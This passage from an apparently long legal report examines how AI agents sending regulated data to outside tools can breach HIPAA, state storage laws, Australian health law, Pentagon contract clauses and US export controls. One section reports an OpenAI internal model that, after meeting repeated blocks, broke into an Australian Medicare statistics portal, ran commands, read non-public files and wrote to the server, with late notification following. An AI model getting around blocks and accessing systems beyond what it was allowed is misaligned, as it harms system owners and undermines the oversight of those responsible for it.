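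The economic cost is harder to measure. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that localisation and related rules would reduce economic output by 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. These are modelled effects of rules that countries had proposed or passed, not observed losses, and they predate companies' present dependence on cloud services. For agents, the main drawback is probably reduced access to AI models. A company that has to process everything within a small country may have to use a weaker model on local machines, because developers run their strongest models in relatively few places.

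A rule that requires only a local copy addresses the supervisor's concern at moderate cost, but an agent can still send the data abroad without breaking the rule, as long as the local copy stays in place. A rule that forbids any foreign copy can prevent this, and ordinary software can enforce it fairly easily by blocking connections to machines outside the country, if the company knows where those machines are. It also rules out most foreign tools, backups and models. That restriction may be justified for a narrow class of records, such as payment data, where a regulator can name the benefit, but it is much harder to justify for all personal data.

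## Health records and defence contract data

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), has no general ban on storing or processing medical records abroad, whereas Indian law requires payment data to be kept in India. Whether a disclosure is lawful under HIPAA depends mostly on who receives the record and what contract the recipient has signed. An agent can therefore break HIPAA even if the record never leaves the US.

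### The contract HIPAA requires

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and the doctors, hospitals and other providers that bill electronically. It protects information that identifies a person and concerns their health, their care or payment for that care. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits such information on a covered entity's behalf is a "business associate".

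A covered entity must sign a business associate agreement with any such company before sharing the information. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the agreement sets out how the company may use and disclose the information and requires the company to protect it. The company is also directly liable under HIPAA if it goes beyond the agreement, fails to secure the information or doesn't report a breach. A business associate needs the same kind of agreement with its own subcontractors. So if a hospital buys an agent from a software vendor, the vendor needs an agreement with the company that runs the model.

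HHS also says a hospital may use a cloud provider that stores records outside the United States, if the two have a business associate agreement and otherwise comply with HIPAA. Location matters only in the risk analysis that every covered entity and business associate must carry out. HHS notes that storing records overseas may make them more vulnerable and the protections harder to enforce, and that a hospital should consider whether hacking is frequent in the country where they are stored.

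Encrypting health records doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement under HIPAA. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, a cloud provider that holds only encrypted records and has no key is still a business associate. Under US export law, however, the same encryption could mean that sending a drawing doesn't count as an export. HIPAA exempts conduits that only pass data along, such as internet carriers, but translation and transcription tools do more than that.

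HIPAA lets providers share information for treatment without an agreement, so a doctor may send a patient's record to a surgeon in Zurich who is treating the patient. An agent could make the same disclosure on the doctor's behalf. HIPAA does not apply to a patient who gives the record to their own agent, because patients are not covered entities.

The government has enforced the requirement against a hospital whose staff chose a convenient tool on their own. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement over the records of more than 3,000 people, which a provider had stored on a cloud server without an agreement. The provider, Oregon Health & Science University, paid $2.7 million in 2016. The settlement also covered stolen laptops, so the sum doesn't show what the missing agreement alone would have cost. The cloud service was an ordinary commercial one,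 and storing the records there without an agreement was a violation whether or not anyone stole them. An agent that chooses a tool from a directory does much the same as those staff, but faster and with less chance that a colleague will notice.

### Health rules that turn on place

Other US health rules do take account of location. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and private insurers run part of it under the name Medicare Advantage. If one of these insurers, or a company working for it, uses an offshore subcontractor that handles members' health information, the insurer must send the government an attestation within 30 days of signing the contract. The attestation describes the information, explains why the subcontractor needs it and confirms certain safeguards. An American-owned company counts as offshore if its staff do the work abroad,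 and having access to the information counts as handling it. The insurer's duty is to report the arrangement, which it can't do for a tool it doesn't know about.

States run Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, with federal money. Federal law forbids them to pay anyone outside the country for care under their Medicaid plans. The agency that oversees the programme said in 2010 that the ban doesn't extend to administrative work, such as claims processing. The ban applies to payments, and any limits on data usually come from the states. In 2014 the health department's inspector general found that only 15 of 56 Medicaid agencies had their own rules on sending administrative work offshore, and four of those banned it. Many insurers and hospitals also sign Medicaid contracts that contain separate offshoring clauses, so a hospital has to read each contract.

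Since July 2023, Florida has required health care providers that use certified electronic records software to keep any patient information stored off their premises, including in a cloud, physically in the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Texas passed a similar law in 2025, which covers records stored from January 2026 and doesn't allow storage in Canada. Both laws concern where the information is kept, and are much less clear about whether a nurse in Manila may open a record on a server in Miami.

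Australia's restriction is tighter but covers fewer organisations. My Health Record is a national online system of summaries of people's medical histories. Under section 77 of the My Health Records Act 2012, the system's operator, the operators of its repositories and portals, and registered contractors must not hold or take its records outside Australia. Nor may they process or handle related information abroad, or let anyone else do so. The system's operator is exempt for information that identifies nobody.

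Because the Australian rule bans processing abroad, a contractor whose agent sends a record to a model in Singapore breaks it even if the provider deletes the text at once. Whether this would break the Florida law is arguable. The Act's list does not include ordinary hospitals and clinics. Once a hospital has downloaded a patient's record into its own files, its agent may be able to send the copy abroad under the general privacy law, which mainly requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient protects it.

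### A referral in Tampa

Suppose a hospital in Tampa, Florida, uses an agent to prepare referrals for its heart specialists. A family doctor sends a letter, a voice recording and a discharge report in Spanish from Bogotá, where the patient fell ill on holiday. The agent must summarize these on one page.

The model runs at an American provider's endpoint in Virginia, and the provider has signed a business associate agreement. This transfer is lawful as long as the agreement covers the service the agent uses. Providers may limit an agreement to named products, so the hospital has to check separately whether it covers features such as web search.

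The recording goes to the hospital's transcription tool. The company that runs the tool is American and has signed an agreement, but it processes audio in Dublin and keeps recordings for 30 days to investigate errors. HIPAA allows this if the hospital has dealt with the risks. Florida's law doesn't, because the recording contains patient information and stays on a server in Ireland. If the company deleted the audio within seconds, the hospital could argue that the audio wasn't stored there.

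The agent next needs a translation of the Spanish report. The model could translate it, but the agent picks a medical translation tool that someone in the IT department added to its list for a trial. The tool's operator, staff and servers are all in Atlanta, and the operator deletes every text as soon as it has returned the translation. Sending the report there satisfies Florida's storage law. It still breaks HIPAA, even though the report never left the country and the tool was probably quite secure, because the operator has no agreement with the hospital.

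The transfer to Ireland breaks only the state law, and the transfer to Atlanta breaks only the federal one. A filter that blocked foreign addresses would have stopped only the Irish transfer, while limiting transfers to companies that had signed agreements would have stopped only the one to Atlanta.

Under HIPAA's simpler method for making a record anonymous, the hospital would have had to remove 18 kinds of identifier from the report, including exact dates of admission and discharge and most place names smaller than a state. If the model had removed only the patient's name and address, it would still have sent protected information. The hospital could instead have had the model do the translation itself, because the model's provider was already going to receive the Spanish text.

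Under HIPAA, the disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment covers the kind of information, who received it, whether anybody acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The Atlanta company's quick deletion would help if the company can prove it. If the hospital can't show a low probability of compromise, it must tell the patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the mistake. To do so, it needs a log showing which tool received what data.

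If the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer may also have to report the Dublin operation. The insurer would know about it only if the hospital had disclosed it.

### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The Tampa agent sends out records on behalf of the hospital that holds them. In June 2026, an agent working for a foreign company took files from a government health portal. The agency Services Australia runs a public website with statistics about Australia's universal health insurance scheme, which is also called Medicare.

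EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model was trying to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the published figures. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

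Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. The transcript of his *Press conference* (2026) dates the research to 18 June, while Information Age puts the break-in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. The two accounts agree because it was still 18 June in California.

According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Albanese confirmed that the agent had opened both public and non-public files and had written files to the server.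 Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as saying that the data were aggregated statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data.

Accounts conflict on whether the model obtained credentials (passwords or keys). EconoTimes reported in October that, according to OpenAI, the model had. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and may have worded this loosely. If the report is right, OpenAI's first notice to the government was wrong on an important point, because credentials can give access to other systems.

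The non-public files very probably left Australia. Unless OpenAI was running its internal research model there, the data crossed the border as soon as the model read them. Australian ministers talked about unauthorised access and late notification but not export, which is understandable because the My Health Records Act protects a different system and the statistics identified nobody. If the server had held patients' records, the agent would have moved them abroad in the same way.

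A requirement to keep the data in Australia would have made no difference, because Services Australia had not sent anything abroad and the portal was a domestic system run by an Australian agency. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for non-public files, and the task could have been finished with published figures.

OpenAI did not email Services Australia about the breach until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that the company began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

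In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that agencies had designed their procedures for malicious attacks and had no good way to recognise an incident like this one.

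The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. In November ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor, but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

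### Controlled unclassified information

US defence contractors already have a reporting deadline of this kind, under contract terms that protect sensitive but unclassified information.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The government may hold it, or a company may create or hold it on the government's behalf. The National Archives keeps a register of the categories, which include export-controlled information, some health records and technical information with a military use. If the Ohio supplier makes its titanium bracket under a Pentagon contract, the drawing is almost certainly CUI, but the supplier's own payroll is not.

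The Pentagon adds its own terms to government contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Clause 252.204-7012 covers most contractors that hold CUI, and they must pass it on to subcontractors that will handle CUI. It applies to information that the government supplies or that the contractor develops while performing the contract. If the agent summarizes the drawing for a sub-agent, the summary can therefore be covered, even if it omits the warning printed on the original.

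The contractor must secure its own systems to NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements in the version the Pentagon uses. If it uses an outside cloud service to store, process or transmit CUI, that service must meet security requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. In January 2024 the Pentagon explained that a service without formal approval has to show, through an assessment by an accredited outside firm, that it meets all of those requirements.

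An inference endpoint has to meet this test. Several large cloud companies sell access to strong models through approved government versions of their services. Smaller tools are a bigger problem, because few translation services in a public directory are likely to have paid for such an assessment. The Pentagon also generally treats encrypted CUI as CUI, so a contractor can't avoid the requirement by encrypting files before uploading them.

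A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause's definition of a compromise includes unintentional disclosure to unauthorised people. If the supplier learns on Monday morning that its agent sent the drawing to an unapproved translator, it should assume that the deadline is Thursday morning. Such a rule would not have counted the weeks before OpenAI discovered the June break-in, but it would not have allowed the four weeks between recording the breach and emailing Services Australia.

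The clause doesn't require the data to stay in the United States, and FedRAMP Moderate approval doesn't guarantee it. Clause 252.239-7010 sets a location rule for companies that supply cloud services to the Pentagon itself. Such a company must keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the data are on Pentagon premises or the contracting officer allows another location in writing. It may use the data only as the contract permits, and must tell the contracting officer if a third party, such as a foreign court, demands them.

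The Ohio supplier that uses an agent to buy forgings is mainly concerned with the 7012 clause. A software company that runs the same agent as a cloud service for an Air Force depot must also keep the data in the United States, including on every downstream system the data passes through.

### Certification at the end of 2026

For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own word that they met the security standard. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme is meant to check compliance at three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information and requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 simple requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors check them.

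The Pentagon is still phasing in the programme. The rule that put it into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, and at first the Pentagon mainly asked for self-assessments. The second of four phases was due to begin on 10 November 2026, when the Pentagon intends to start requiring companies to have a Level 2 certificate from an accredited outside assessor to win many contracts that involve CUI, though it may delay the requirement in some of them. The last phase is due in November 2028. The Pentagon has estimated that more than 76,000 companies will eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment.

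At the end of 2026, a supplier like the one in Ohio may hold an outside certificate, may have only assessed itself, or may be working under an older contract that doesn't mention CMMC. The 7012 clause can bind it in each case. CMMC changes how the Pentagon checks compliance but largely keeps the existing duty to use suitable cloud services.

A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. The assessor examines a defined set of systems and outside services. If an engineer then connects a new tool and the agent sends it a drawing that contains CUI, the data has gone to a service that nobody assessed, and the confirmation can become untrue within hours. The official who signs the next one would need to know every tool the agent can reach.

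### Meeting the contract and breaching export control

A contractor can satisfy the 7012 clause and still make an illegal export. Suppose the Ohio supplier's endpoint has FedRAMP Moderate approval and runs in Virginia, where an Indian engineer employed by the provider reads the drawing in a log. The clause doesn't require the provider's staff to be US persons, so the supplier has probably kept to its contract. But the engineer's reading of the drawing is a deemed export to India. If the provider also has an approved data centre in Ireland, sending the drawing there would be an export too.

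A supplier can just as easily break the clause without exporting anything. This happens if its agent sends the German notes to a translation company in Columbus that employs only US citizens and keeps all its servers in Ohio, but lacks FedRAMP Moderate approval or its equivalent. An export licence doesn't remove the clause's requirements. A licence might let the supplier send the drawing to a forging shop in Germany, but if that shop is a subcontractor, the clause also applies to it and restricts the cloud services its own agent may use.

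Some CUI isn't export-controlled. A spreadsheet showing which air bases are short of brackets contains no technology, so in most cases an agent could send it to a colleague in France without breaking export law. If the Pentagon has designated it as sensitive operational information, the agent still can't put it through an ordinary spreadsheet tool. The government can also mark CUI as off limits to foreign nationals, which may exclude a reader who would be allowed under export law.

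The agent's list of tools needs to record what each approval covers, because a legal department that has cleared a tool for only one of these purposes may call it "approved for defence work".

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

Rules on where data is stored do little to control who can access it, as the Pentagon found in 2025. In July that year, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data, and had done so for nearly a decade.

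When a system needed work, an engineer abroad explained the job to a "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, who entered the engineer's commands. This was meant to keep the foreign engineer from touching the data and let the escort stop anything harmful. But ProPublica found that many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that escorts had to trust that the commands were harmless because they couldn't really tell.

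Microsoft said its engineers had no direct access to customers' data and that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon described escorted access but didn't mention engineers in China. ProPublica showed a serious risk, but not that anyone had stolen data.

This arrangement did not require data to leave the country, so it could comply with a rule that government data must stay in the United States. Whether it involved an export would depend on what the engineers saw. An engineer who wrote a command and learned only that it had worked would have received no technical data. If the escort sent back an error message containing part of a controlled file, that would be an export to China.

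Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review of other contracts. In August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit. The Pentagon then changed its security requirements to bar cloud vendors from using staff in China and to make them keep detailed records of maintenance by escorted foreign engineers. In December 2025 Congress banned access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the annual defence act.

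These changes fix this case well but protect less well against a tool vendor's subcontractor, because the Pentagon depends on vendors to report who their engineers are and where they work. Microsoft is one of its largest suppliers, yet the department's leaders learned of the arrangement only through journalists. The operator of a small tool that an agent calls twice a month would get far less scrutiny.

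The escorts are also in a similar position to an employee who has to approve an agent's commands. Approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it understands the command and can see where its output will go.

### What each rule requires of a destination

The health and defence rules differ in what a company has to know about a tool before its agent sends data there.

| Rule | Contract with the operator | Certification | Place | Nationality or location of staff |
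|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Required, with set contents | None required | Only a factor in the risk analysis | No rule |
| Medicare Advantage offshore conditions | Required, with added safeguards | None, but the insurer must send an attestation | Work abroad triggers the attestation | Location of staff counts, not nationality |
| Florida storage law | HIPAA's rule applies | None required | United States, its territories or Canada | Unclear for access from abroad |
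| My Health Records Act, section 77 | No substitute for location | No substitute for location | Australia, for processing as well as storage | Handling from abroad is banned |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | The clause passes to subcontractors; cloud providers must support incident reporting | FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent | No rule | No general rule, but markings on CUI can restrict readers |
| DFARS 252.239-7010 | Direct contract with the Pentagon | Pentagon authorisation, in most cases | United States or outlying areas | The Pentagon's cloud requirements restrict staff |

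An agent's host can keep a list of tools covered by a signed contract or a FedRAMP approval and refuse to call any others. A server's region and the nationality and location of a vendor's staff are harder for software to check because they can change without the customer's knowledge.

A single record may also have to meet several of these rules at once. A company that runs clinics for the US armed forces holds patient records that HIPAA protects and that are usually also CUI. Before its agent can send a soldier's referral to a transcription tool, the tool's operator needs both a business associate agreement and the right security approval, even if the server is in Florida or Texas.

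## What it means to breach a rule unknowingly

Nobody at the Ohio supplier meant to export the bracket drawing. How much that helps the company depends on which rule it broke and what its people didn't know.

Someone who breaches a rule unknowingly may know the rule but not the route the data takes. For example, a buyer knows that export law covers a drawing, but neither the buyer nor anyone else in the building knows that the tool translating it runs in Frankfurt.

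An engineer may know exactly where a tool runs but not know that the data is regulated. They could send the tool the German notes, for example, because the notes carry no export notice and look like ordinary shop instructions.

A person may also breach a rule unknowingly because they don't know the law. A manager can know that a part is military and that an Indian colleague will read about it, but not know that telling a foreign colleague in the next office can count as an export.

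Agents mostly add to ignorance of the route and the status, because nobody need have typed an address or opened the drawing.

### Strict liability and degrees of fault

Ordinary civil violations of US export law carry strict liability, which means a regulator can penalise a breach without proving what anyone knew or intended. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations, prohibits any action contrary to the regulations, whatever the violator's state of mind. A separate paragraph covers people who store, use, sell or forward an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. The statute behind the EAR, in the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, has the same structure and reserves prison for people who act wilfully. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil export penalties under an earlier statute.

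So if the German notes reach Frankfurt without a required licence, the supplier has committed a civil violation, whichever kind of ignorance it claims. Its ignorance may still reduce the penalty, because the statute lets the Commerce Department consider culpability.

Other regimes require some fault. The table gives the maximum penalty for one violation.

| Regime | State of mind for a civil penalty | Maximum civil penalty | State of mind for a crime | Maximum criminal penalty |
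|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | None for an unlicensed export; knowledge for some other violations | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | Wilfulness | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| ITAR | None for an unlicensed export | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | Wilfulness | $1 million and 20 years |
| Secrecy order | None mentioned | No fine, but the owner can lose the patent and any compensation | Wilful disclosure, with knowledge of the order | $10,000 and two years |
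| GDPR transfer rules | Intent or negligence | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | Set by each member state | Varies; in France, €300,000 and five years |
| US bulk data rule | Knew, or reasonably should have known | $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | Wilfulness | $1 million and 20 years |
| HIPAA | None, but penalties rise with fault | $73,011, or $2,190,294 for wilful neglect left uncorrected | Knowing disclosure | $50,000 and one year, rising to $250,000 and ten years for commercial gain or malice |

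The civil penalty amounts for the EAR and the bulk data rule are in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, and the ITAR amount is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations and Penalties*. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but they are still using the 2025 figures. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) explains that the White House budget director cancelled the increase because a government shutdown had left statisticians without the price data for October 2025. General sentencing law can raise the smaller criminal fines.

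The maximum fine for export violations applies to each violation, and an agent can commit many in one task. If it sends a controlled drawing to a Frankfurt endpoint at each of twenty steps, BIS could in theory count twenty exports, with a combined maximum of about $7.5 million. The supplier may worry more about other sanctions, since BIS can bar a company from exporting and the Pentagon can suspend it from government contracts over an export violation.

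HIPAA penalties can apply without fault, but the minimum rises with the degree of fault. Under HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), a hospital that did not know of a violation, and would not have known with reasonable diligence, faces a minimum of $145. The minimum is $1,461 if the hospital had reasonable cause and was not wilfully neglectful. For wilful neglect, it is $14,602 if the hospital corrects the problem within 30 days and $73,011 if it doesn't. For most of these tiers, HHS applies lower annual caps than the law allows. A hospital that did not know faces at most $36,505.50 a year, according to *HHS raises HIPAA violation penalties effective January 28 2026*, a company blog post. The hospital in Tampa would struggle to qualify for that tier, because its IT department had put the translation tool on the agent's list and could have checked for an agreement.

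### Fault under the GDPR and the bulk data rule

On 5 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in two cases that regulators may fine a data controller under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. One case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that Berlin's regulator had fined about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. Under the ruling, a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. The regulator also doesn't have to show that any manager acted or knew, because a company answers for anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business.

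Suppose the company in Lyon says nobody knew the translation service was outside the EEA. It would then have to convince a regulator that it could have been unaware that an agent choosing freely from a public directory would sometimes pick a foreign service, which would be hard to argue. Its defence would be much stronger if it had approved a tool hosted in Spain and the operator had moved the server to Singapore without telling the company.

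The other case, about a Covid app in Lithuania, concerned a controller's liability for what others do on its behalf. A regulator can fine the controller for a processor's conduct unless the processor acted for its own purposes, or departed so far from the agreed arrangements that the controller cannot reasonably be considered to have consented. This exception helps a company whose tool operator breaks its contract, but it is of little use to a company whose agent has just found the tool, because there are no agreed arrangements to depart from.

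Fault matters only for fines. A regulator can order a company to stop an unlawful transfer even if the company was entirely blameless.

The bulk data rule prohibits Americans from "knowingly" making certain deals, but it defines the word to include what a person reasonably should have known. If a bank's agent sends customers' records in bulk to the translation server in Oregon, the bank can't defend itself simply by saying it never asked who owned the server. A regulator would consider what a bank handling that much sensitive data ought to have checked, and might expect less of a corner shop.

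### Ignorance as a defence to a crime

Ignorance is a better defence to a criminal charge. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a person generally acts wilfully if they know that their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law it breaks. A buyer who honestly believed that the drawing never left Ohio, or who had no idea that the law restricted it, would not have acted wilfully.

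Ignorance of the data's status is a weaker defence once someone has been warned. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from Air Force research on drones, and took related files to China. University officials had told him export controls applied. In 2011 an appeals court upheld his conviction under the ITAR's parent statute, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. If the supplier's compliance officer has told an engineer to keep the German notes away from outside tools, the engineer can't defend himself by saying he never looked up their classification.

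The secrecy order offence applies only to people who know about the order, so an engineer cannot commit it if only the legal department knows. HIPAA's criminal offence is stricter. The US Justice Department concluded in 2005 that "knowingly" in the statute means knowing the facts, not the law, so a nurse who knowingly sells a patient's record can be guilty without having heard of HIPAA.

### The EAR's definition of knowledge

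Despite strict liability under the EAR, some civil violations require knowledge. These include dealing with an item after an illegal export and giving someone a password that will lead to an unauthorised release.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge in section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers that awareness from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person" and from "a person's willful avoidance of facts".

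An IT manager who reads that a tool's servers have moved to Shenzhen, and still lets staff use the tool for controlled drawings, consciously disregards a known fact. A manager who suspects the move and tells staff not to ask the vendor wilfully avoids learning a fact. If nobody at the company considered where the servers were, the company was careless but did not know, because the definition of knowledge requires awareness, even if the regulator infers that awareness.

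The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness more exactly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact very likely exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The decision is the obvious starting point for a company arguing that it only failed to look, although it doesn't interpret the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

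US foreign bribery law has used the same "high probability" test since 1988, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have used it since 1996, according to Compliance Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University. In bribery cases, the test covers companies that pay a local middleman and deliberately avoid learning where the money goes. An AI agent is fairly comparable to the middleman, because a company can use either to distance itself from a decision.

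In 2004 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing "high probability" in its definition of "knowledge" with "more likely than not", which is easier to prove (Federal Register, 2004). BIS never adopted the change, so the old wording remains.

### A tool description that nobody read

Suppose the translation tool's description lists Frankfurt as the service's location. The host puts the description into the agent's working text, the model reads it and calls the tool, and no person sees the description. Does the supplier know that the notes are going to Germany?

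The supplier could first argue that the definition of knowledge depends on awareness. BIS infers knowledge from facts "known to a person", and the EAR define a person as an individual, a firm, a government or another organisation, which leaves out software. If the model isn't a person, the law has no one's awareness to attribute to the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On this argument, a company doesn't know every description in its logs, just as it doesn't know the contents of every unopened letter in its post room.

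BIS could reply that the supplier, through its agent, used the description to choose the tool, so it should not be able to deny knowing what the description said. BIS's guidance to exporters says "Do not self-blind" and tells companies not to cut off information that would normally reach them. It also says that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. If a clerk had read the description and chosen the tool, the supplier would probably have known what it said. If the same did not apply to an agent, a company could improve its legal position by replacing the clerk with one.

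Some cases bear on whose knowledge counts, but none settles the question. Export Law Blog discusses Amplifier Research, whose export manager, Timothy Gormley, invented licence numbers and lied to colleagues about whether exports needed licences. Gormley went to prison for 42 months. BIS also charged the company, including with acting with knowledge, and the company settled for a suspended fine of $500,000. Export Law Blog objected that senior management had ignored no warning signs. A reader replied that never auditing the export programme might itself be wilful avoidance. Because the case settled, no court decided between these views. BIS has also charged another exporter with knowledge based on an outside tip-off that the recipient may never have read.

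In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether the owner of a trading program knew that buyers were making a mistake when the program sold them cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and believed from the writing of the program up to the trades. That approach works less well for a language model than for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody at the supplier wrote the rule by which the model chose Frankfurt.

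The supplier has the better argument on the EAR's wording if nobody had reason to suspect a foreign host. Each warning sign that somebody ignored weakens the argument. It would be very weak if an administrator had reviewed a log in which the model wrote "this server is in Germany", or if the company already knew that the same agent had caused an earlier export.

Under the bulk data rule and HIPAA, not knowing usually doesn't excuse the company, because the test is what a reasonable organisation would have found out. It is reasonable to expect a company to read a one-paragraph description of a tool before connecting it.

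### Whether an agent can store data "intentionally"

The EAR's encryption exclusion does not apply if anyone intentionally stores the encrypted data in a country under a US arms embargo. Suppose the supplier's agent encrypts old drawings with a key that only the supplier holds, looks for cheap storage, and puts the files on a server in Shenzhen. If that counts as intentional storage, the exclusion does not apply, and the supplier has sent military technology to China without a licence.

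The supplier would say that nobody in the company wanted or expected the files to go to China. It could add that "intentionally" must mean something narrower than "with knowledge", a term BIS defines and uses elsewhere in the same regulations.

BIS could answer that the upload was hardly an accident, because software acting for the supplier chose a named server over the alternatives, unlike a provider that copies a backup to the wrong place. An employee who chose the same server to save money would have stored the files there intentionally, and the supplier would have trouble separating itself from that choice.

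The EAR don't define "intentionally", so both arguments are possible. Hacking law raises a similar problem, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that such laws are not well equipped to cover what autonomous agents do. His testimony supports the supplier's reading of "intentionally", but he was arguing that the law has a gap, and BIS would not have to accept that its own rules have the same gap.

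The sensible reading is that intent depends on what people decided. If the supplier had limited the agent to American regions, a copy that ended up in Shenzhen would not have been stored there intentionally. If it let the agent choose any region, including Chinese ones, BIS has the stronger case, because a person decided to allow that outcome. A supplier that relies on the exclusion should expect to have to prove it qualifies.

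### User, deployer, developer and tool operator

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of responsibility for harm to consumers as still wide open. There is more guidance for regulated data, because each regime already has a way to identify the responsible party.

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". That authority comes from a principal party in interest, one of the parties that benefit most from the transaction. The ITAR don't define "exporter" but use it in much the same way.

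The Just Security article considers a user in China who gets controlled technical data from an American model. The user is the recipient, so cannot be the exporter. The article concludes that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Its control is imperfect but greater than anyone else's. Civil liability is strict, so the company would not automatically escape it if the user had tricked the model. The argument is limited to closed models, which the developer usually also deploys. Neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on the question.

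The article's test of who controls the sending identifies a different exporter when an agent moves its user's own data. Here the exporter is the Ohio supplier, which already holds the drawing, connected the translation tool, gave the agent access to the files and benefits from the quotations. The model's developer never had authority over the drawing, even though its model wrote the tool call.

In two advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009 and 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of data that customers put on its service, because the customer is the principal party in interest. BIS assumed a fairly passive provider, though. A company that sells a finished agent with its own search service and storage built in has control over where the data goes that the customer lacks. It is closer to a freight forwarder that picks the route, and BIS can penalise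 forwarders as well as exporters.

The tool operator can also be liable. The EAR prohibit causing, aiding or permitting a violation, without mentioning knowledge, while the ITAR equivalent applies only to people who act "knowingly or willfully". So an American vendor whose sub-agent passes the bracket brief to a model in India may face a claim under the EAR even if it did not know what the brief contained. A claim under the ITAR would be much weaker. The same EAR provision could in theory apply to the model's developer, but supplying a general-purpose model that someone else connects to a foreign tool causes an export only remotely.

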